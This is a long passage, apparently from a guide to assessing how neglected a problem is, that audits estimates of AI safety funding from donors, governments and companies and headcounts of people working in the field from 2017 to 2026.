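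Capability research may complement AI safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) reports an argument by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows at a rate equal to a yield multiplied by a number that rises with the share of computing power devoted to safety. The model allows for the effect Amodei describes because the yield can depend on how capable the company's models are. But Gan's numerical scenario keeps the yield constant at all levels of capability, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

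In Gan's model, capability research also increases the danger, because more capable systems are harder to control. The same work can therefore make safety research both more productive and more urgent. Some of it, such as training models to follow instructions, may also replace work that safety researchers would otherwise do. A single weight for all capability research can't represent these effects. It makes more sense to ask whether growth in each kind of capability research would leave safety researchers with less to do or allow them to do more.

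### When indirect effort changes a ranking

Gavin Leech estimated that academics in neighbouring fields might contribute as much to AI safety as the people working on it deliberately. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed that such work makes AI safety less neglected than it looks. But he replied that almost every problem gets some indirect effort, so counting it lowers AI safety's rank only if AI safety gets more of it than the problems it is compared with.

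When the two kinds of effort are substitutes, "greater" must mean greater in proportion to direct effort. Suppose one problem receives $10 million of direct effort and another receives $1 billion, so the first looks 100 times as neglected. If weighted indirect effort is nine times direct effort for both, their effective totals are $100 million and $10 billion, and the ratio is still 100. But if weighted indirect effort is $90 million for each, the totals are $100 million and $1.09 billion, and the ratio falls to about 11.

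This is why Todd expected spillovers to matter most for problems that appear very small. Todd thought spillovers probably made AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to global priorities research, the study of which problems deserve the most attention. Todd added that very neglected problems in general are not as good as they first seem. The $1 million that 80,000 Hours assumes every problem receives only partly corrects for this. A problem with $100,000 of direct effort and $20 million of weighted indirect effort would score 10 under that assumption but 7.4 on its effective total.

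AI safety looks larger now than it did when Todd wrote. Adding a $90 million spillover to the $566 million that the donors in Manifund's table gave in 2025 would lower the neglectedness score by only about 0.1. But companies now spend far more on making their models reliable, so the spillover has probably grown too, perhaps as fast as the donations.

Leech accepted that equal spillovers would leave the ranking unchanged, but thought the absolute amount still mattered because safety researchers need to know whether thousands of capable people are about to start doing similar work. For example, a charity that expects academics to make AI systems robust can spend its money on a part of the problem they are likely to ignore.

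## Counting money from donors and governments

Published estimates of AI safety funding range from about $9 million for 2017 to $1.85 billion for 2026. Most of that growth is real, but the estimates are based on different counting rules, and the recent totals contain errors that an assessor can partly correct.

### Estimates from 2017 to 2023

Versions of one post, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, give both Sebastian Farquhar's figure of $9.09 million for 2017 and AI Impacts' forecast of $10.5 million for the same year. The post measures what safety organisations spend rather than what donors give. The difference between the two figures changes the crowdedness score by only 0.1 points.

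80,000 Hours estimated that $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Its figure for 2019 was about $40 million, but that covered only money connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The philosopher Toby Ord put the 2020 total between $10 million and $50 million.

An overview from 2023 followed a more explicit rule. It covered research on risks from advanced AI and excluded work on fairness, privacy and jobs. Its figures for the four main funders in 2022 add up to about $117 million:

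- $73 million from Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving
- $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX
- $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn
- $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects.

The overview left out Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF to avoid counting the same money twice when the LTFF granted it out. It also left out Future Fund grants made after the start of August 2022, because recipients had to return many of the later ones when FTX went bankrupt.

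For 2023 it added $45 million from other sources, including company safety teams and $11 million for academic research. Of that $11 million, $10 million came from a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency for basic research. But Open Philanthropy was paying $5 million of the programme's two-year budget of $20 million, so about a quarter of the $10 million was philanthropic money. Anyone who also counts Open Philanthropy's grants in full will count that quarter twice.

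Farquhar's total and Manifund's $566 million for 2025 follow different rules, so it is safer to measure growth by following one funder. Open Philanthropy gave $73 million in 2022 and committed $168 million in 2024. In 2025 it committed $351 million and changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

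### What Manifund's table adds up to

Manifund, a small grantmaker, published the fullest recent list of donors in its November 2026 bulletin, which covers 13 funders. The last column of the table below describes what each 2026 figure measures.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | 2026, expected ($m) | What the 2026 figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Expected grantmaking |
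| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target from a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | Money it plans to mobilise |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Its total for all causes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 | A private communication |
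| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 | One year's share of a pledge |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the LTFF | 1.2 | 4 | Money left when the LTFF closed |
| **Sum** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The sums mix targets, pledges, guesses and actual grants. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so checking its row matters most.

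### Four totals for one funder

There are at least four defensible figures for what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety alone. The grants publicly listed by its main AI fund total $324 million. The organisation also reports committing $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new groups). Manifund gets $409 million by adding $85 million from a second fund to the $324 million. That second fund covers global catastrophic risks in general, so some of its grants may have little to do with AI.

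The public list is also incomplete. The CEO's letter mentions more than 200 grants for technical safety in 2025, while the list has only 189 AI grants of every kind. The gap is much wider in 2026. Manifund found that three large commitments were missing: $160 million for Resolution (a new alignment research organisation), more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into the field. Together they come to about $240 million, as much as the main AI fund's list showed for the year so far. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million.

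The best figure for 2025 is therefore probably $351 million. Counting only grants on the main AI fund's list gives $324 million. The figure rises to $436 million if the $351 million leaves out all the work in the catastrophic risk fund and all of that work concerns AI.

There is no reason to subtract biosecurity funding from the $1 billion for 2026. Manifund's profile describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics, but Manifund took the number from a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. In that post, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants with money from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. Coefficient Giving also reports biosecurity funding separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026.

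### Money that appears twice

When a foundation gives a dollar to a regranting fund and the fund passes it to a researcher, both organisations report a dollar of grants. The assessor can remove the duplicate by subtracting transfers between funders on the list:

net total = all grants by listed funders − grants from one listed funder to another.

Manifund warns about this overlap but thinks it makes little difference to the total, and the available figures support this. In 2025 AISTOF, which pays for urgent projects, gave $1.75 million through Manifund's platform. Manifund also lets selected experts, called regrantors, make grants from their own budgets. They gave $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, and some of it may have come from other funders in the table. Even if every dollar that AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF gave in 2025 came from other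 funders in the table, the overlap would be $22 million, or 4% of the total.

In 2026 the LTFF closed and put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several donors fund projects together, so that money appears in two rows. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and expects to give $11 million in 2026. Some of the same money may therefore be counted twice, as Coefficient Giving's commitment in 2025 and as BlueDot's grants in 2026. An assessor who looks for transfers only within a single year will miss this overlap.

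A larger overlap could come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures. He is giving $29 million through SFF and about $5 million through Lightcone Commons in 2026. If Coefficient Giving's $1 billion includes those gifts, they are counted twice too. Adding everything that BlueDot and Manifund hand out, and the LTFF's $2 million, brings the largest plausible overlap to $55 million, only 3% of the 2026 total.

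### Commitments and payments

Large grants often last several years. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three. Together the grants add $138 million to the total for 2026, but they pay for only about $58 million of work a year if both organisations spend evenly.

A simple correction spreads the money over the life of the grants. If a typical grant lasts two years and the funder pays half in each, then

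payments this year = (commitments this year + commitments last year) ÷ 2.

This correction puts Coefficient Giving's payments at $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026, compared with commitments of $351 million and $1 billion. Commitments exceed payments by more when a funder is growing fast, so the correction matters most for a field like AI safety.

The gap between money committed and money paid out is wider still at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. By late September 2026 it had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, about a quarter. By December it had approved $1 billion and paid out several hundred million, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

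Much of that money has nothing to do with AI safety. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in funding for scientific datasets. The AI resilience programme is the closest to AI safety, and in June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for it. But the programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and by November the foundation hadn't published a list of the grants.

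Manifund's figure of $250 million for 2026 therefore looks high, and $130 million is a better central estimate. If only a quarter of that goes to making AI models safe, the right figure is about $33 million.

Manifund enters zero for the foundation in 2025, even though the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports. Zero is probably about right, because the foundation launched its first fund for community nonprofits that year, also with $50 million, and helping a local newspaper use AI doesn't make AI systems safer. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, similarly include donors and organisations that try to reduce extreme risks from AI, and separate them from those using AI as a tool for other good causes. They admit that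 the line between AI safety and AI ethics is blurry, since people on both sides work on privacy, manipulation and independent audits.

### Rows that are too broad and funders left out

Several of Manifund's other rows cover more than AI safety. SFF recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, of which roughly $29 million went to AI and the rest to biosecurity, longevity, forecasting and other causes. If the share is the same in 2026, about $9 million of its $64 million would go to causes other than AI. Macroscopic also funds animal welfare and work on democracy, and its $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes combined.

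The figure for the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, seems to describe fundraising. According to a job advertisement from August 2026, Astralis had mobilised more than $60 million so far that year and planned to reach about $100 million by December. The advertisement also lists a goal of $100 million in *grants*, but for 2027. In its first 18 months, Astralis raised and deployed only a little over $30 million.

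Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has removed the page that gave its $200 million target. Its AI giving slightly more than doubled in 2025, to $60 million, and another doubling would bring it to $120 million.

The table also leaves out some funders:

- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed $7.1 million in grants for 2025.
- The AI Safety Fund, which an industry body runs, gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.
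- The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings between scientists from different countries, as Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records.
- Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports just over $1 million for those six months.
- Mercor, a company that connects experts with AI developers, has promised $5 million for safety research.

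Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds new safety organisations, doesn't publish an annual total. Nvidia's gift of computing power for British research works out at $50 million a year, but it isn't cash, so it belongs in a separate column.

Grantees' announcements can reveal funders that lists of donors omit. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Manifund's table omits two of them, the AI Safety Fund and a policy research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

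Grant databases also help find this funding. Manifund's database, Trace, listed $2.8 billion in AI safety grants from more than 700 funders when *Announcing Trace* (2026) introduced it in August. By 1 November it listed $3.5 billion from more than 800. Some of the increase must be new grants, but searching longer also turns up old ones.

Trace also has weaknesses. AI software assigned most of its cause labels, and Manifund fills gaps with its best guesses when funders report nothing. For example, it estimates that AISTOF has given $47 million in total, but it has itemised only 9% of that. Trace's estimate of AISTOF's giving in 2025 matches the bulletin's figure of $15 million, but Manifund produces both, so the match doesn't confirm the number.

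### A corrected range

The table below applies these corrections. The low column uses the largest deduction that seems reasonable for each item, and the high column uses the smallest. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 low | 2025 best | 2025 high | 2026 low | 2026 best | 2026 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Manifund's rows | 566 | 566 | 566 | 1,852 | 1,852 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient Giving | −85 | −58 | +27 | 0 | 0 | +46 |
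| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 0 | −217 | −120 | 0 |
| Longview | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 | 0 | 0 |
| Astralis | 0 | +10 | +20 | −80 | −40 | 0 |
| Macroscopic's other causes | −15 | −8 | 0 | −50 | −25 | 0 |
| SFF's other causes | −7 | −6 | −4 | −11 | −9 | −7 |
| Money counted twice | −22 | −4 | −2 | −55 | −16 | −5 |
| Funders left out | +12 | +12 | +12 | +6 | +13 | +13 |
| **Corrected total** | **449** | **512** | **619** | **1,365** | **1,655** | **1,899** |

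Some of these entries are judgement calls. For Macroscopic, the low column counts half the money as going to AI, and the best estimate counts three quarters. For Astralis in 2026, the low column uses $20 million, the annual pace of its first 18 months, and the best estimate uses the $60 million it had mobilised by August. The $46 million in the high column for 2026 is what Coefficient Giving's catastrophic risk fund had listed for the year by October. The 2026 best estimate also assumes that the Future of Life Institute gives as much as it did in 2025.

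By this count, donors committed about $510 million in 2025 and will commit about $1.65 billion in 2026. Manifund's totals are 11% and 12% higher, respectively. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for more than half of the correction for 2026, and regranting, the problem Manifund warns about, accounts for less than a tenth.

Counting payments instead of commitments makes a bigger difference. If we apply the two-year rule to Coefficient Giving and assume that the OpenAI Foundation pays out a quarter of its AI resilience money this year, the totals fall to about $420 million for 2025 and $1.23 billion for 2026. Payments are better for estimating how much work is happening now, but commitments are more useful for a problem with a deadline several years away, since grantees will have spent the money by then.

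These corrections don't matter much when comparing AI safety with a very different problem. The range for 2025 is 0.3 points on the crowdedness score, from 4.4 to 4.7, and the range for 2026 is about as wide. The corrections are more useful to a grantmaker who wants to know how much money a particular kind of work will get next year. If that grantmaker assumes the OpenAI Foundation will put $250 million into AI safety and it puts in $33 million, some good projects may go unfunded.

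### Public money

Governments pay for AI safety through research councils, defence agencies, specialised institutes and regulators. Their budgets are harder to use than grant lists because a single programme often serves several purposes and may include private money.

The Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on keeping AI systems under human control, is a good example. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. New partners have since joined, another £12 million has brought the total to £27 million (about $35 million), and the programme has announced its first 60 grants. Its backers include public bodies in Britain and Canada, but also Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. Two other backers, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, already appear in Manifund's table. The backers haven't published how much each gave.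 If half the money is public and the programme spends it over two years, governments are contributing about $9 million a year.

In the United States, AI Forge offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year of research. NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run the programme with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Twenty awards would total about $30 million, roughly three times the estimated public share of the Alignment Project's funding.

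Counting all the money from a broader programme can easily inflate a total of this size. In 2022 Britain's research funding agency announced £117 million, about $150 million at the time, for centres that train doctoral students in AI. Trustworthy AI was one of the subjects, along with health, defence, agriculture and the creative industries. Counting the whole programme would add $150 million to the total, spread over several years. If a tenth of the students work on safety, the right amount to add is $15 million.

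These grants give a minimum figure for public spending. A full count would also include the running costs of UK AISI and of similar institutes in Asia, the American standards centre, other DARPA and NSF grants, and the programmes of ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research. Whoever does the count would have to decide how much of the EU AI Office's budget to include, since the office helps enforce a law that covers many kinds of AI harm.

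Suppose, with invented figures, that governments spend $100 million a year on safety research and testing, $200 million on regulation and enforcement, and $500 million on security work. Adding each category to the $512 million from donors in 2025 gives these results:

| Public money included | Public total | Total with donors | Crowdedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $512 million | 4.6 |
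| Research and testing | $100 million | $612 million | 4.4 |
| Regulation and enforcement as well | $300 million | $812 million | 4.2 |
| Security work as well | $800 million | $1,312 million | 3.8 |

Government research grants are the easiest to include because they serve the same purpose as a donor's grants, and a call for proposals usually states its aim. An American university lab that wins an AI Forge award for interpretability may need less money from Coefficient Giving.

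The case for counting spending on regulation is weaker. If the problem is misalignment, the total should include only spending on staff who supervise the most capable models. Even their work may not reduce what a donor can achieve. A regulator that requires safety tests needs good ones, so its spending can make research on testing more valuable.

The main concern with security spending is counting it the same way for donors and governments. Coefficient Giving's $351 million includes grants for security, and the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme includes defence against cyberattacks. An assessor who accepts these figures should also include government work of the same kind, such as helping AI companies protect their models from theft. General cyber defence of hospitals and power stations should be left out of both totals. If the private figures can't be split, it is better to show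 the total with and without security.

### Auditing a funding estimate

The following steps work for any problem, and an assessor with little time should start with the largest rows.

1. Write down the problem, the year and the date of the estimate. Grant lists change after the year ends. In two weeks, the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's catastrophic risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million.
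2. Add up the rows yourself, and mark each one as a payment, a commitment, a target or a guess.
3. Trace the largest figures to the funder's own statement, and check which causes it covers. Treat two sources that copied the same number as one source.
4. Remove grants for other causes, and transfers between funders on the list. Look for transfers from the previous year too.
5. Spread multi-year grants over their terms, or label the total as commitments.
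6. Search for missing funders by starting from the grantees. Keep donated goods and computing power in a separate column.
7. Add public money by category, after taking out any private contributions.
8. Give a low, a best and a high figure, and show which correction moves the total most.

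## Counting people

Another way to measure the resources going to a problem is to count the people who work on it. Assessors usually count full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on AI safety count as one. They list the organisations in the field, estimate the staff of each, and multiply by the share of time that goes to the problem:

headcount = sum over all organisations of (staff × share of their time spent on the problem)

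Organisations often publish their staff numbers on their websites. Estimates of what share of their time those staff spend on the problem are mostly guesswork, and it is hard to list every organisation in a field where dozens of groups have started since 2023.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) collects earlier figures for the number of people working on AI safety. Those for 2021 and 2022 range from fewer than 100 to 450. Benjamin Todd got 100 by multiplying about ten research groups by about ten researchers each. The 450 were committed members of the effective altruism movement who worked on AI safety in any role. The two figures cover different groups of people, so neither is clearly wrong.

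Loose definitions cause similar problems in counts of the whole AI workforce. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita warn in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026) that most methods can overestimate its size because they don't distinguish people who build AI systems from people who use AI tools in other jobs or people whose jobs AI may change.

### Hilton's estimate for 2022

The best-documented early headcount is by Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, who published *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* in January 2023. He counted researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on technical safety or on AI strategy and governance, but included only the time they spent on existential risks. He left out people still training for the field, engineers who build general AI systems that safety researchers might use, and indirect effort such as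 most work on AI ethics.

Hilton made three estimates from different data. The first used AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff. The second adapted Gavin Leech's estimate, which includes a share of academic computer science. The third adapted McAleese's list of organisations. The table shows the mean of each estimate, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Data | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs | Sum of means |
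|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |

He combined them with a geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product:

technical = (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

governance = (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

The sum is 419 people, which Hilton rounded to 400, with about three quarters in technical work. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would have given 458. The geometric mean is less affected by one very high figure, which makes sense when an estimate is as likely to be double the truth as half of it.

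Hilton's 90% interval for the total runs from 200 to 1,000. That is 1.4 points on the crowdedness score, from 7.4 down to 6.0.

AI Watch and McAleese's list give almost the same total, while the version adapted from Leech gives nearly twice as much, probably because it includes academics. Whether to include them depends on the counting rule, so averaging the totals would not resolve the difference. An assessor who wants to count only staff of known safety organisations would do better to use about 350 than 400.

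Hilton spent about two days on the estimate. An earlier version, which took him three to four hours, came to 300. He stopped there because he doubted that more work would change anyone's decision. He was probably right, since going from 300 to 400 lowers the crowdedness score by only 0.25.

One commenter objected to counting only people who work "directly" on existential risk, because many other researchers do technically indistinguishable work. The commenter also worried that such counts would put off AI researchers who were starting to take the risk seriously. Their reaction doesn't affect the number, but the overlap in work is the usual weakness of counting people by the purpose of their work.

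### Support staff

Research organisations also need people to run their finances, hiring and events. Hilton estimated these complementary roles separately. For each organisation with enough data in AI Watch, he compared the number of researchers with total staff in 2022, then applied the average ratio to the whole field. His mean estimate was 770 FTEs, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357.

An interval that starts at two people is not very informative. The mean also implies nearly two support staff for every direct worker, which seems high for a field of small nonprofits. AI Impacts, for example, had two researchers and two support staff in 2022, according to McAleese, who checked its website.

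Adding the 770 to Hilton's total would bring it to about 1,190 and lower the crowdedness score by 0.9. Including academics roughly doubles the total and lowers the score by about 0.6, so including support staff makes more difference.

Who gets counted should depend on the comparison being made. If the headcount for another problem includes everyone on the payroll, the AI safety headcount should too. Someone deciding whether to become a safety researcher may care more about the number of researchers, because an accountant doesn't use up promising research ideas.

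### McAleese's count for 2025

McAleese's 2022 post listed 277 technical and 86 non-technical FTEs, or 363 in all, which he rounded to 400. His September 2025 update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, puts the field at about 1,100 FTEs, of which 600 are technical and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy.

For the update, he used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to look for organisations. He then checked each one's team page, LinkedIn data and publications, and made what he called an "intuitive guess" at the number of FTEs.

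The first version listed 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 people at 45 non-technical ones. A reader then noticed that Apart Research, a research nonprofit, appeared twice, with 10 and 40 people. McAleese merged the two rows into one with 30 people, and his technical figure fell to 604. The revised text gives 49 non-technical organisations with 500 people, but the table still lists 45 with 489. The total still rounds to 1,100.

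Six organisations appear in both the technical and the non-technical table: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Epoch AI, UK AISI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This may not be a mistake, because one organisation can employ both kinds of staff. MIRI's technical entry ends in 2024, when its advocacy entry begins, so its staff aren't counted twice. For the other five, the smaller of each organisation's two entries add up to 55 people. Even if McAleese counted all of them twice, the total would be only 5% too high.

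His growth rates are less reliable than his totals. He fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025 and found that technical staff grew 21% a year and technical organisations 24%. For the non-technical side he gives about 30%, but he based that figure on a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls over time.

The curves also assume that every organisation has always had as many staff as it had in 2025. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. The model's estimate for 2015 is about 50 people across the field, but a commenter who was around at the time remembered at most 30. Overestimating the early figures makes growth look too slow. In 2022 McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing, and he estimated technical growth at 28% a year.

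### Who is missing and who shouldn't be there

In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI argued that McAleese had counted the staff of AI safety organisations rather than everyone working on AI safety. The researcher said this left out many academics who work on safety full time without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. It also included some employees who work on other things, but the researcher expected the omissions to matter more. McAleese agreed that he was using these staff as a proxy for the size of the field, and said he might add an "other" category.

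The same commenter pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call their work AI safety. The technical table has only one group in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University. Another reader listed three missing policy groups: Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. McAleese replied that he had not come across them in his search.

By contrast, the table overcounts staff at some broad institutes. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, but a researcher there said it covers a wide range of ethics and humanities topics, and perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very advanced AI. The researcher expected a similar problem with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which McAleese listed at 15 FTEs. McAleese said he had guessed the relevant share of each organisation's staff and could lower the Leverhulme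 figure. Several readers thought his numbers for safety teams at AI companies were too low.

Individual rows are unreliable. The Center for Human-Compatible AI went from 25 people in McAleese's 2022 table to 10 in 2025, and the researcher who works there would put it at 18. But these errors tend to cancel out. Correcting that row would add 8 people, while correcting the Leverhulme row would remove about 19. A missing organisation, though, always lowers the total, so someone with a day to improve the count should spend it looking for missing groups, starting with China and the universities.

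### How much of the rise is growth

The total in McAleese's tables rises from 363 people in 2022 to 1,093 in 2025, and a row-by-row comparison shows where the increase comes from.

| Part of the change | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Organisations that started in 2023 or later | +428 |
| Organisations already on the 2022 list | +131 |
| Older organisations that appear only on the 2025 list | +261 |
| People under "Other" in 2022, a row the 2025 tables don't have | −90 |
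| **Total change** | **+730** |

The top two rows are mostly real growth and make up about three quarters of the rise. The remaining 171 people come from a change in who McAleese counted. He added older organisations he had previously left out, such as the AI Now Institute and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and dropped a row for independent researchers, students, and participants in training programmes.

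The division is approximate. The Leverhulme Centre's count rose from 4 people to 25, but if only a quarter of the 25 are relevant, the number of relevant people hardly changed. The 2025 technical table also includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train researchers or give them somewhere to work. Hilton would probably have counted many of them as support staff.

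Government bodies account for 135 of the 428 people at new organisations: 75 at UK AISI, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An assessor who leaves regulators out of the money total should also leave the European AI Office out of the headcount.

Growth can only be measured properly if the same organisations are eligible for the count in both years. If we leave out the "Other" rows and the older organisations that McAleese added later, the field grew from 273 people to 832, or 45% a year. If we include those older organisations and assume they already had their present staff in 2022, it grew from 534 to 1,093, or 27% a year. So the field probably doubled or tripled in three years.

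McAleese also reports that the number of researchers with the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300. This is consistent with rapid growth in policy research, though some of these researchers may only have relabelled their existing work.

The late additions also give a rough idea of how many people the 2025 count misses. A commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep going up. In 2022 he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was over 100. The commenter inferred that the true current number is probably 50–100% higher than the count. McAleese answered that he had added organisations, but also that assuming constant staff numbers raises all the early figures.

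That second explanation weakens the commenter's inference, but the lists support a figure near the lower end of the range. The 2022 count left out organisations that now have 261 people. Some of the 90 people under "Other" may have worked at those organisations, and subtracting all 90 leaves 171, or 47% of the 363 he did count. If the 2025 list misses as large a share, the true figure for 2025 is about 1,600. Some of the 261 must have joined after 2022, which would lower this figure, but including academics who don't use the safety label would raise it.

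### "A few thousand people"

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* now gives a higher estimate, that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, but no breakdown. It suggests that McAleese's 1,100 may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. This isn't quite accurate, since his tables include the Ada Lovelace Institute and several ordinary university research groups. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, repeats the estimate of a few thousand for people who focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks.

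The field has grown, but the definition of the problem has also broadened. Hilton counted only work on existential risks, while 80,000 Hours says that not all of the few thousand people focus on power-seeking AI. 80,000 Hours also gives its 2022 estimate as 300, which Hilton had already revised to 400. A reader who takes "a few thousand" to mean 3,000 would conclude that the field had grown tenfold, but McAleese's lists suggest that it doubled or tripled.

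Both 80,000 Hours articles compare the few thousand people with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, including support staff. A fairer comparison for a count of AI safety researchers would be the more than 1,000 scientists the charity says it employs, which is still about as many people as McAleese found in all of AI safety.

Nobody seems to have published a full headcount for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the safety staff at AI companies alone might fit on one transatlantic flight. If the organisations McAleese tracks kept growing at 27% to 45% a year, they and any new ones would have had about 1,400 to 1,600 people by September 2026. Donors' commitments roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, so hiring may have sped up, but a grant approved this autumn may not pay salaries until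 next year.

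## Counting safety work inside AI companies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta employ about a tenth of the people on McAleese's 2025 lists. Their share of the money may be much larger, because their researchers are expensive and use a lot of computing power. Company spending may therefore be the largest entry in the resource total for AI safety. It is probably also the least certain, because the companies publish less about their safety work than most donors publish about their grants.

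Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%. That implies operating costs of about $15 billion for the quarter, or $60 billion a year at that pace. The true figure is probably higher, since adjusted figures usually leave out some costs. If 1% of the $60 billion went to safety, Anthropic would spend $600 million a year on it, more than the roughly $512 million that donors committed in 2025. Accounting rules require a listed company to report what it spends on research and development, but not how much of that goes to safety.

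### What is public

McAleese's technical table lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, for a total of 90. His governance table adds ten each for Google DeepMind and OpenAI but has no row for Anthropic, and neither table includes xAI. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so the 25 people McAleese counted there across both tables would be less than 1% of its staff.

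These figures are already out of date. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had moved dozens more in the preceding months. The latest transfer alone involves more people than McAleese's count of technical safety staff at all four companies combined. But an assessor would need to know how many of the transferred employees will work on catastrophic risks rather than on problems such as fraud.

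Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of labour. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. People still have to check what the agents produce, so one safety researcher with agents isn't equivalent to seven researchers. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. But 40 researchers can probably run many more experiments now than 40 could in 2025.

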